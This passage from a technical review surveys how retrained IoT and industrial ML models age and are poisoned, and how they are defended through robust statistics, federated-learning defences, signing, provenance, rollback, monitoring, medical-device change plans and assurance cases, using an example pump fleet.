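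The attacker wanted to hide a later denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a target with traffic. In the main scenario, the attacker controlled one entry point to the network and could add traffic there but not delay or remove anyone else's. The added traffic made large swings in volume look normal. The table combines these results with those in a fuller paper, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009).

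| Poisoning | Added traffic | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% |
| One week, one point of entry | 4% on average | 8% |
| One week, one point of entry | 10% on average | 24% |
| Three weeks, increasing gradually | 5% more each week | 50% |
| One week, full knowledge of present and future traffic | 10% on average | 38% |

The last attacker is unrealistic, and the researchers included it to find the limits of the method. The gradual attack is more worrying. Before each weekly retraining, the operator removed everything the detector had flagged, but the detector had already learned from the previous week's poisoned traffic, so it let through a little more each week.

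ANTIDOTE, the defence proposed in 2009, replaces variance with a measure based on medians. For the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median distance from the median is 1. If the last reading becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to 44 but the median distance stays at 1. A few extreme readings therefore have much less influence on what the detector treats as normal.

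Rubinstein and colleagues found that, without poisoning, the robust detector showed no significant difference from the ordinary one in missed attacks or false alarms. Under moderate poisoning, the ordinary detector approached the performance of random guessing, while the robust one did much better. This is good evidence that robust statistics help protect a detector with a simple structure, but a neural network offers no change as simple as replacing variance with a robust measure.

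### Infected devices behind honest gateways

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of an intrusion detection system for smart homes. A gateway in each home trains a model on the normal traffic of each type of device and sends the model to a server, which averages the models from all homes. The attacker knew how the system worked and controlled some household devices, but none of the gateways. The infected devices mixed malicious traffic into their normal traffic, and the gateways learned to accept it.

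The data came from 46 real devices and from Mirai, malware that infects IoT devices and uses them in attacks. In one experiment with 100 simulated gateways, 20 had infected devices, and these added 35 malicious packets for every 100 normal ones. If all gateways had equal amounts of normal traffic, about 6.5% of the whole training set was malicious. The final model accepted all the malicious traffic and recognised all the normal traffic, so an acceptance test on normal traffic alone would not have revealed the poisoning.

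Nguyen and colleagues then tried two defences on a set of 100 models, 25 of which were poisoned. The first sorted the models into two clusters and discarded the smaller cluster. The second limited the size of each update (clipping) and added random noise to the average.

| Defence | Malicious packets per 100 normal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 30 | Poisoned models removed |
| Clustering | 20 | All malicious traffic accepted after three rounds |
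| Clipping and the most noise | 20 or more | All malicious traffic accepted after four rounds |

The noise also reduced the model's recognition rate for normal traffic to 94.2%. The model would then treat about 6 in every 100 normal samples as suspicious, which would make the detector very hard to use even if the defence had worked.

These gateways were simulated and their data came from the same set of recordings, so the data were probably more alike than data from real homes. Greater differences between uncompromised homes could make poisoned models harder to detect. The experiment is six years old, but Vassilev and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025. They write that determined attackers can get around aggregation rules designed to exclude malicious updates, and that clipping updates and adding noise help somewhat but usually reduce accuracy.

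### Why robust aggregation misses moderate updates

Suppose 75 unpoisoned gateways send values for one parameter, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 25 poisoned ones all send 100. The average is 25, which would ruin the model. The median is only 0.33, so a server that takes the median instead of the average limits the damage.

If the poisoned gateways send 1 instead, the average is 0.25 and the median is again 0.33. The median now does slightly worse than the average because the false values lie within the honest range. Robust aggregation protects against extreme updates, but an attacker who stays within the normal variation between devices can still shift the result.

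The defence can also remove valid updates. If 2,000 of the 10,000 pumps have new bearings, their updates may form a separate, smaller cluster. A server that always discards the smaller cluster would then lose the only updates that describe the new bearings, and the shared model would keep missing failures of those bearings. Before using this rule, the company should check which pumps it excludes when there is no attack.

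### False readings in an industrial plant

In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) studied poisoning attacks on neural networks that learned to reconstruct normal sensor readings from an industrial plant and raised an alarm when the error was too large. Operators retrain such detectors because plants change. In an earlier study of one test plant, drift between two recording periods had made a detector trained on the older data useless.

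The attacker controlled one or more sensors and knew their past readings and the detector's design, but could not enter the protected control network. Only readings that raised no alarm went into retraining, so the poisoned readings had to go undetected. The retrained detector also had to keep working normally on unpoisoned data. The attacker aimed to make the detector accept a later attack, such as a false report of a low water level while a tank overflows.

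Kravchik and colleagues report that poisoning worked on artificial data and on recordings from real test plants. They also tried it on a simulated chemical plant whose controller responded to the false readings, and found that a plant under active control is harder to poison than a recording. The controller's responses can make the poisoning easier to detect or less effective. A pump sensor that only monitors vibration lacks this protection, because nothing in the pump responds to the sensor's readings.

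This is a severe test because it assumes that the attacker knows the detector in detail. Kravchik and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems. They also note that spare sensors protect less well against deliberate attacks than against faults, since sensors in the same place usually have the same protection and often the same supplier.

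### Comparing versions on trusted data

A company can keep a reference set of readings whose outcomes its own engineers have confirmed, and never use it for training. It would release a new version of the model only if that version performed adequately on this set. Most of the work is inspection. At one hour per bearing, confirming 200 failures would take 200 hours, and the company would have to repeat some of the inspections whenever the equipment changed.

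A reference set detects broad damage better than targeted damage. If 50 pumps of a rare type account for one failure in 200, a set with 200 failures may contain only one from those pumps. A poisoned version of the model that misses it scores half a percentage point lower, which is well within the tolerance of most acceptance tests. The company would need extra examples from each group in which a missed failure would be especially serious.

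Some defences use test accuracy to filter the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that adds one example at a time and rejects any that lowers the model's accuracy. Applying it directly to 200 new failure records would require about 200 additional trainings, although later methods need less computation. The method also handles drift poorly. A failure at low vibration may be the first genuine sign that the new bearings behave differently, but the filter would reject it if it lowered accuracy on a reference set of old bearings.

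Filters work better when poisoned examples make up a large share of the data. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously difficult to defend against and cite a proof that some attacks on subgroups cannot be prevented. They recommend access controls and records of the data's origin, in addition to statistical checks.

### What a signature proves

When the company releases a new version, it can sign the file with a private key. Each pump then uses the matching public key to check the signature before installing the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. A common type of signature adds 64 bytes, or 0.2% of a 32 kB model.

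Signing protects model versions during distribution, but the company signs a model only after training it. If tampered sensors reported normal vibration on failing pumps, the training server could carry out every calculation correctly and still produce a dangerous model with a valid signature. Likewise, the honest gateways in the smart-home experiment could have signed every poisoned update they sent.

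The company could also sign a digital fingerprint of the training data, which would let an auditor confirm which records went into a version of the model. The fingerprint would not show whether the readings were true, so the company also needs evidence about the sensors.

Device attestation provides some of this evidence. A protected part of the device measures the software running on the device and sends a signed report to a server, which compares it with the approved software. *Methods for Requirements Engineering, Verification, Security, Safety, and Robustness in AIoT Systems* (Pasin, Ménétrey and colleagues, 2024) presents attestation mechanisms intended to close the gap between checking a device and using it, when an attacker could change the software.

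Kravchik and colleagues list four ways to falsify a sensor's readings. The defences above work against only some of them:

| How the readings become false | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Someone reprograms the sensor | Attestation |
| Someone replaces the sensor | A secret key stored in the original |
| Someone sends false data over its connection | A signature on each reading |
| Someone influences the sensor from outside | An inspection or an independent measurement |

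In the last case, the sensor runs approved software and signs exactly what it measures, so the attestation and signature checks pass. Signing an hourly summary adds only about 1.5 kB of data a day for each pump, but every signature and attestation report also uses battery power. A sensor without protected hardware may not support reliable attestation, and replacing 10,000 sensors would cost far more than the extra data.

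### Provenance and rollback

Data provenance is a record of where each reading and label came from and who has changed it. It matters most after the company discovers an attack, because the company can then use it to remove the data of one sensor or contractor and retrain on the rest. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a technique that traces a model's wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it. The company can act on the result only if it knows which device supplied those examples.

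Keeping such records is harder when several organisations share data. *Trusting Data Updates to Drone-Based Model Evolution*, by Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, proposes a method for exchanging data and training models among organisations that may not trust one another, using drone swarms as an example. The pump company has a similar problem with its sensor supplier and its repair contractor. Even a complete record contains false readings if the source supplied them, so provenance helps more to limit and repair the damage than to prevent it.

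Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the model, needs little storage, since all 120 versions of a 32 kB model take up less than 4 MB. Choosing which version to restore is harder. If the company discovers in December that poisoning began in June, last month's version is no safer than the current one, and the company has to go back to the May version.

Restoring an earlier version also discards what the model has since learned from legitimate data. If the 2,000 pumps received their new bearings in July, the May version would miss about 10 more of their failures each month. The company would need to inspect those pumps by hand until it had trained a replacement on data it trusted.

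Rollback also creates a problem for signatures, because old versions still have valid ones. An attacker with access to the distribution server could send the pumps an outdated model with a known weakness. To prevent this, pumps should refuse any file with a lower version number than their current model. If the company wants to return to an old model, it can give that model a new, higher version number and sign it again.

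### When poisoning looks like drift

Rubinstein and colleagues found that the six months of Abilene traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attack. They therefore generated stable artificial traffic for their 2009 tests of gradual poisoning. They explain that a detector in changing conditions cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. Their results show that gradual poisoning can succeed in stable conditions, but the tests do not measure how often it would succeed when real traffic drifts.

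A simplified example shows why gradual poisoning is hard to distinguish from normal drift. Suppose a company that monitors pumps discards readings more than 10% above the previous month's average and retrains its model on the rest. If every pump's reading rises by 5% a month, the company discards nothing, and after a year the model treats a level about 80% higher as normal. If the readings had risen by 80% all at once, the company would have discarded them.

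Worn mountings across an ageing fleet could produce the same slow rise as tampering, and no test of the readings alone could then distinguish them. Comparing each month's readings with the first month's instead of the previous month's would raise an alarm in month three, when the readings are 10.25% above their starting level, but the company would still have to find out why they had changed.

Automatic retraining skips that step. When a drift alarm starts retraining, an attacker's readings both trigger the retraining and supply its data. The acceptance test may not help if its cases come from the same period, because a poisoned model can score better than a clean one on test data that contain the same false records.

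An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection before the new data go into training. If tampering caused the change in a tenth of the affected pumps, inspecting 30 of them at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one such pump, assuming the crew could recognise tampering. But if an attacker had altered only 5 sensors in a fleet of 10,000, inspecting 30 pumps at random would have about a 1.5% chance of finding one. The company should also regularly inspect the pumps whose failure would do the most harm, even when their readings have not changed.

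## Field studies, practitioner surveys and incident reports

Experiments can show that inspections or a second drift test would help, but finding out how many companies use them takes studies of models in service and of the people who maintain them. Most of these studies concern cloud software, so applying their results to pumps, vehicles and wearables requires some caution.

### How models age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's age as the time since it was last trained. Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, on each of 32 datasets, which gave 128 combinations. The datasets covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks.

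For each combination they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They then compared the mean squared error at the two dates:

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀).

A value of 1.5 means the error has grown by half. Across 20,000 such runs with random dates and ages, models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations. Some declined slowly. One neural network stayed accurate for a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear model on the same dataset remained accurate throughout. In other cases the median error barely changed but the spread widened, which an operator who watched only the average would miss.

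Vela and colleagues simulated the deployment of these models on stored data, so nobody acted on the predictions and the correct answers were always available. The 20,000 runs overlap heavily, since eleven years of Basel weather contain only about eleven separate training years. The 91% therefore describes these datasets and is not an estimate of how many deployed models degrade. It could be too low for systems like the pumps, because Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted.

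They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which data drift can trigger but not fully explain. Some of their models stayed accurate although the data had clearly shifted, which agrees with Dasari's findings on card transactions. Their claim that models can also fail when the data have hardly changed is less certain, because the relationship between the inputs and the predicted quantity, P(y | x), can change while the predicted quantity itself looks steady.

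Retraining also changed what the models relied on. When the researchers refitted a linear model of hospital waiting times to successive three-month windows, a patient's age raised the predicted wait in some windows, lowered it in others and had no effect in the rest. A company that has explained one version's predictions to an auditor may have to explain the next version's differently.

*MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) compares ways of deciding when to retrain, using demand forecasts from a working delivery platform that covers 32 areas. The paper argues for a live setting because academic sandboxes leave out the mixture of new data, retraining and drift that operators face. However, the platform's operators presumably learn the true demand soon after each forecast, so the study avoids the delayed and altered labels that make pumps a difficult case.

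### How teams choose a retraining schedule

The best-known interview study, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), is dated but unusually specific. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintained models in production, each for 45 to 75 minutes. Two worked on autonomous vehicles and one on computer hardware, while most of the others worked on software services such as advertising, banking and chatbots.

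The 18 engineers' retraining intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and none of them reported a scientific procedure for choosing one. One engineer's team started each training run as soon as the last one finished, which took three to four hours. Another team retrained every day so that a stale model could never do harm for longer than a day. Some teams could not retrain without freshly labelled data and had set up groups to produce labels. At one company, the junior analysts who labelled the data often contradicted each other, and the company did not know how to settle the conflicts.

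Eighteen people are too few to support a general claim. Even if 18 randomly chosen teams all lacked a scientific procedure, up to about 15% of all teams could still have one. Shankar and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and through open calls on Discord, Slack and Twitter, so their sample was not random.

### How teams test a new version

Several of these organisations released new versions in stages, usually one to four, with more users at each stage. One engineer said the whole process could take several months. The pump company could not do this for every monthly version, because the next version would be ready before the previous one had finished its trial.

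A common early stage is shadow mode, in which the new version makes live predictions that users never see. Shankar and colleagues point out that shadow mode cannot evaluate a product with a feedback loop, because nobody responds to them. It would partly work for the pumps. If only the new version flags a pump, no crew visits, so the company learns whether the pump fails. If the old version flags it too, a crew replaces the bearing, and the company again has to inspect the removed part.

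Test sets also changed over time. At one company, three people met every week to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar examples for the next test. The vehicle companies tested particular situations, such as roundabouts and cyclists, instead of relying on average performance. An engineer at one of them said the company had become fairly conservative and would rather hold a model back than release a bad one.

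This practice helps with rare groups whose results are hidden in an average, but the engineers did not mention that if the test set changes every month, this month's score can't be compared directly with last year's. To compare them, the company would have to run the old versions on the new cases too.

### Which alarms people ignore

The interviewed engineers could measure almost anything but did not know when a measurement should raise an alarm. One said that thresholds were missing "because no one knows how to set those predicate values". Another found commercial monitoring useful mainly for explaining a drop in performance after it happened. In a later paper, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar and Garcia report that too many false alarms led engineers to silence alerts, which could hide real drops in performance. They do not report what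 share of alarms engineers ignore.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Respondents complained of alert fatigue and difficulty setting thresholds, and some still monitored by hand because the automated tools were too complex or did not fit their problem. Seventy per cent had met problems in production, including falling accuracy, slow responses and security violations. The other 30% may have had fewer problems or may not have noticed them. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners in which most production models had no monitoring.

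This sample has its own bias. Over a third of the respondents lived in Pakistan, most of the 91 came through social media adverts or direct messages on LinkedIn, and 28 came from a paid panel. More importantly for IoT, edge platforms such as mobile devices made up only 6% of the reported deployment environments, and about one respondent was an IoT engineer. The results therefore better describe the people who might run the pump company's cloud service than those who look after its sensors.

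Academic work on the subject has a similar gap. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how teams monitor, document and govern models in production. Many propose an architecture or test a prototype, and fewer follow a system through long use. One phishing detector, for example, found drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second, but these figures don't measure whether anyone made a better decision as a result.

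The review's breakdown by stage of work has 34 entries for deployment and 30 for monitoring, but only one for data labelling. Labelling is the stage that most needs study for predictive maintenance, because a crew's repair can turn a correct alarm into a false label. The choice of studies also depended partly on judgement. The two reviewers' agreement at the full-text stage had a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might have chosen a noticeably different set.

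### How many medical devices have change plans

Medicine should offer better records, because American regulators publish a summary of each device they authorise. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for the predetermined change plans described earlier. The published summaries make these plans easier to count than private retraining schedules, but the counts still differ.

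Carvalho (2025) found 15 AI devices with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) up to the end of 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found 28 devices with plans among those authorised in 2024 alone. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter by Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), covered three years, and Eglovitch (2026) reported its figures in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, covers only radiology.

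| Count | Devices covered | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Carvalho | AI devices up to the end of 2024 | 15 |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Dabek and colleagues | 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 | 43 (5.4%) |
| *Evaluating Transparency* | 870 radiology AI devices, data to April 2026 | 34 (3.9%) |

Almarie and colleagues found 28 plans for 2024 and the preprint found 22 in radiology for 2025, which makes 50, but Dabek and colleagues found only 43 for all devices in three years. These numbers cannot all be right if they count the same thing. One likely reason for the conflict is the source data, since the FDA's public database disagreed with the summary for the individual device for 9 of the 34 radiology devices, and the researchers had to decide case by case. The lists of devices also seem to differ, since 794 devices in three years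 is an average of 265 a year and Almarie and colleagues had only 168 for 2024.

In all four counts, most AI devices have no change plan. Many manufacturers avoid needing one by not changing the model. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, manufacturers generally lock these models after authorisation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* attributes this practice in Europe to the cost and paperwork of a new assessment. The reform would introduce change plans there too, but only for changes that a manufacturer can foresee when applying.

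### What the plans allow

In radiology, most of the planned changes involve retraining on new data, making the software work with more equipment, or improving the algorithm. The public summaries averaged 5 on the preprint's completeness scale of 0 to 8. None described continuous performance monitoring with drift thresholds that would trigger retraining, though the confidential plans that the FDA reviewed may include such thresholds.

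Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of the 43 plans reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol for making them and 72% an impact assessment. About three quarters included a plan for notifying users. Of those, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and only 33% a notice in the software. A doctor who has used a device for a year could easily miss a change announced in the instructions.

### One device after an approved change

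Fibresolve is cloud software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. Its maker changed it under an approved plan, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
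| Patients without it whom it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients (96.7%). Version 2 was right about six more patients, so it must have been right in eight of the ten disagreements and wrong in two. Those two are negative flips, errors that the update introduced. This is a good result, but the difference is too small to show that version 2 is better, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues claim only that it is not inferior.

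The test allowed sensitivity to fall by up to ten percentage points. A loss close to that limit would have meant missing about eight more of the 83 patients. But the plan also required the new version to meet the endpoints set for the original device, and the pump company needs an absolute minimum of this kind.

The study provides little evidence about retraining on field data, because no such retraining took place. Version 2 of Fibresolve added a component that uses age, sex and lung function, and the manufacturer trained it on the same patient group as version 1. The 300 test cases date from 2005 to 2018, so they could not reveal drift since then. The manufacturer's researchers did much of the work, and the comparison used stored scans. The study shows that a change plan can lead to a careful test before release, but it does not show how the new version performs in hospitals.

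### Incidents and the limits of public reporting

Naveed and colleagues mention three well-known failures to explain why monitoring matters: the house-price model of Zillow, an American property company; a biased hiring algorithm at Amazon; and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Only the Tesla was a connected machine acting on the physical world. It is established that each system failed, but only inferred that better monitoring would have helped. Naveed and colleagues do not attribute any of the three failures to retraining, so none is a documented case of a retrained model harming a connected system.

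Even a thorough search that found no such case would prove little. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse-event database cannot capture gradual degradation, because a gradual decline is not a reportable event. Such a decline is also hard to see from single cases. For example, version 1 of Fibresolve missed 49 of the 83 patients with the disease. If a later version missed 57, each of the eight additional patients would look just like the other 49, and no doctor would have a reason to report one of them as a fault in the update.

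Researchers also need a baseline for measuring any decline. Of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues examined, only 49 had public figures for both sensitivity and specificity. The Radiology Business article *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event* describes similar gaps among 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023.

Companies often know more about faults than they publish. On-call engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues wrote reports on the faults they had handled during their shift and added new faults to a shared queue, which was often longer than the team could work through. These unpublished reports would be the best evidence of how often retraining causes trouble. Outside medicine, a pump operator may have no database to report faults to.

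To determine whether retraining caused an accident, an investigator would need to know which version of the model was running at the time and have a copy of the version before it. If missed pump failures rose from 40 to 60 in the month after an update, for example, the company could run the previous version on the readings from those 60 pumps. If that version flags 20 or more of them, the update probably caused the rise. If it misses them as well, the pumps have probably changed. To separate bad training data from a programming error introduced in the same release, the company would then have to retrain the model with the old code and the new data. These tests require little computation for a 32 kB model, but they are possible only if someone kept the old version, the readings and the code.

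## Assurance methods for systems that keep changing

Old versions, readings and code also help a company justify a new version before anything goes wrong. Safety engineers usually present this justification as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that in aviation, rail and nuclear power, where engineers have long used assurance cases, a case changes little until the next redesign or certification. The pump company, by contrast, replaces its model 120 times in ten years.

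### A small case for the pump model

Lee and colleagues divide a case into claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose the company tolerates an average of one flooded basement a month from failures that the model misses. The claim is that version 37 stays within this limit. The argument is a multiplication:

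floods per month = failures × share missed × share of missed failures that cause a flood.

The model misses at most 25% of the 200 failures each month, or 50 failures. With one flood for every 50 missed failures, that means at most one flood a month. The evidence is failure records, flood reports and an acceptance test in which version 37 caught at least 75% of failures for each type of bearing. The case also assumes that the sensors are accurate and that crews reach every flagged pump in time.

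| Part of the case | Version 38, same pumps | Version 37, new bearings |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplication | Still valid | Still valid |
| 200 failures a month | Still valid | Count again |
| At least 75% caught | Test again | Test again |
| One flood per 50 missed failures | Check which pumps it misses | Check which pumps it misses |
| Crews reach every flagged pump | Check the number of alarms | Check the number of alarms |
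| Accurate sensors | Still valid | Still valid |

It is not enough for the company to repeat the acceptance test, although only that test refers to a specific version. Suppose version 38 passes the test and catches 80% of failures, but the 40 it misses each month are mostly in pumps beneath buildings, where one missed failure in 20 causes a flood. Floods would then rise to an average of two a month. Or version 38 might raise 300 alarms a month when crews can make only 250 visits.

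The company can check these points only if it knows the version has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model that another firm maintains and may update without notice. If the pump company buys its model from the sensor supplier, it needs a contract that requires notice of every new version.

### AMLAS and its provision for updates

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the safety case for a learned component while developing the component. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

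Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), also from York, describe a similar development cycle in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and work out what the learned component must do to avoid them. For the pumps, the limit of one flood a month becomes a requirement to catch 75% of failures. The engineers then create separate datasets for training and verification, and the developers train the model without seeing the verification data. Independent testers verify the model. If it fails, the developers return to an earlier stage to collect more data or revise the requirements.

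The deployment stage includes a monitoring strategy and an update strategy. Monitoring checks whether the assumptions made during design still hold. The update strategy sets out the immediate response to an alert, how to assess the alert's effect and how to correct the problem. If an alert led the company to discover that 2,000 pumps had new bearings, crews could start inspecting those pumps by hand while engineers worked out which parts of the case had failed. A retrained version would then go through the data, training and verification stages again. The scope and requirements could stay the same if the hazards had not changed.

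This suits monthly retraining in the cloud better than learning on the sensor itself, although 120 rounds of independent verification would be expensive.

Monitoring also has to cover several kinds of gap. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions it was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions but may appear in too few training images. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because of how the developers tuned its training. A monitor that detects only unfamiliar inputs could miss this last kind of gap, just as it would miss new bearings that produce familiar readings.

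### Reopening claims during operation

An assurance case that engineers revise entirely by hand can easily fall behind the system. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose linking each claim to the models, test results and monitors that support it. During design, engineers mark the claims they can check only in operation. They attach a monitor or a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, to each of these claims and estimate how much work renewing the evidence would take.

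A claim reopens if its monitor detects a violated assumption or confidence in it falls below the minimum. After a change to the system, an impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide which evidence to renew first, based on the cost and how much each claim matters for safety. For version 38 of the pump model, the 75% catch rate and the claims about floods and crews would be uncertain until the company repeated the test. The claim about accurate sensors would remain valid.

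Abeywickrama and colleagues demonstrated their method on a scenario in which a wheeled robot patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. They implemented only the design phase. They used two model checkers, programs that examine every state a mathematical model of the system can reach. One checked the robot's functions, and the other calculated probabilities, such as the chance of completing a mission. When the requirements or results of the probability analysis change, their software rebuilds the corresponding part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to link the results of the functional analysis to the case by hand.

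The demonstration therefore supports the idea that part of a case can be generated automatically. The monitors, the reopening of claims and the renewal of evidence after a change still exist only as a design, although a system retrained every month needs these parts most.

### A confidence update in numbers

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to calculate how confidence in a claim should change during operation. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r observations that support the claim and s that count against it,

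b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

Suppose the pump company counts a day as good if no more than four pumps break down without an earlier alarm. It can count these breakdowns on the same day, without waiting for labels. A trial of 18 good days gives b = 0.90, d = 0 and u = 0.10. The next ten days include two bad ones, and the update works as follows:

1. Form an opinion from the ten new days alone. With eight good days and two bad ones, b = 0.67, d = 0.17 and u = 0.17.
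2. Combine them with the earlier evidence. With 26 good days and two bad ones, b = 0.87, d = 0.07 and u = 0.07.
3. Apply a penalty by moving some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from step 1. If the share moved equals that disbelief, b falls to 0.72 and d rises to 0.21, while u stays at 0.07.

Ordinary counting would have given 0.87, only slightly below the original 0.90. Herd and Heinemann add the penalty because a violation may require prompt action, while a good day is only weak evidence of safety. The result is a useful warning signal, but the company should not read it as the probability that the claim is true.

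The company would need another 60 good days to bring belief back to 0.90, and by then it would have replaced the version twice. Each time, it would have to decide how much confidence to carry over, which is again the problem of reusing old evidence. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing uncertainty when evidence becomes stale. The company could do something similar at each release, for example by counting ten days of the old version as one day of the new one, but it would have to justify the ratio.

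Their demonstration used a traffic cone detector in a driving simulator and did not involve retraining. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. A camera frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. When it missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, belief in the claim dropped quickly and then recovered slowly.

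The simulator provided the position of every cone, whereas a car on a real road would need another way to find the missed ones. The method also assumes that successive batches of ten frames are independent, but one hidden group of cones can spoil several batches in a row. The method would then penalize the same event repeatedly.

### Separate guarantees for separate situations

A single confidence figure can hide a model's poor performance on a group of pumps. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address this with contracts for learned components. A contract's assumptions describe the situation, such as the weather and light, and its guarantees describe how reliably the component works in each situation. The method counts successes and failures separately for each situation.

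When the situation is uncertain, the method divides an observation between the possible situations. If a pump has an 80% chance of having an old bearing, a missed failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for old bearings and 0.2 to the count for new ones.

In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 observations, the estimates converged on the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had set. They then applied the method to an object detector and 10,000 images of road scenes. The table gives some results for pedestrians.

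| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure doesn't show the problem in fog. Twenty-two pedestrians are too few for a precise estimate, but engineers can use the result to decide where to test next, or where to restrict the detector's use in the meantime. The method also avoids extreme estimates from very small samples. The images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The estimated chance of detecting such a truck is 33% instead of zero, because the method starts by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

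For the pump model, the company could write a contract with a separate guarantee for each type of bearing in each season. But dividing the observations by bearing type helps only if the company knows something about individual pumps. Suppose 80% of failing pumps have old bearings and 20% have new ones, and the model catches 80% of the failures with old bearings and 30% of those with new ones. If the company knows only the 80:20 ratio, it will divide every observation in the same way and estimate a catch rate of 70% for both types. To estimate the two rates separately, it needs crews to record which type of bearing they remove from each pump.

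The number of situations also grows quickly. Five types of bearing, four seasons, ten sites and three ages of sensor make 600 situations. With 200 failures a month, each would average one failure every three months. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy.

The method also has a limit when models are retrained, because it assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and gives old results as much weight as new ones. If the model caught 80% of failures for a year and then 50% for a month, the estimate would still be 78%. The company should therefore start new counts with each version, which leaves even fewer failures per situation to estimate from. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that contracts have their own versions and change with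 the model, its training data and its operating conditions.

In principle, the guarantee in one component's contract can support the assumptions in the next component's contract, for example from a sensor to the model that uses its readings. Herd and colleagues tested components only one at a time and left combining contracts for later work.

### Certificates that depend on live measurements

The company can use all these methods itself, but an insurer or customer may want an outsider to confirm the results. An ordinary audit examines a system over a short period, and the company might release several new versions afterwards. In continuous audit-based certification, software collects measurements throughout the system's life, and the certificate depends on the latest results.

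Knoblauch and Großmann, in *Continuous Auditing Based Certification for ML-enabled Systems*, divide the work among three parties. The system's owner chooses what to measure and how often. An auditor checks whether the choice is suitable and receives the measurements automatically. A certification body sets the rules and suspends the certificate if the audit results require it. Setting this up takes considerable work. *Continuous certification for MLOps*, a summary from ITEA, the European research programme that supported the project, lists a risk analysis, software for collecting evidence, secure data transfer and enough computing power to run the checks.

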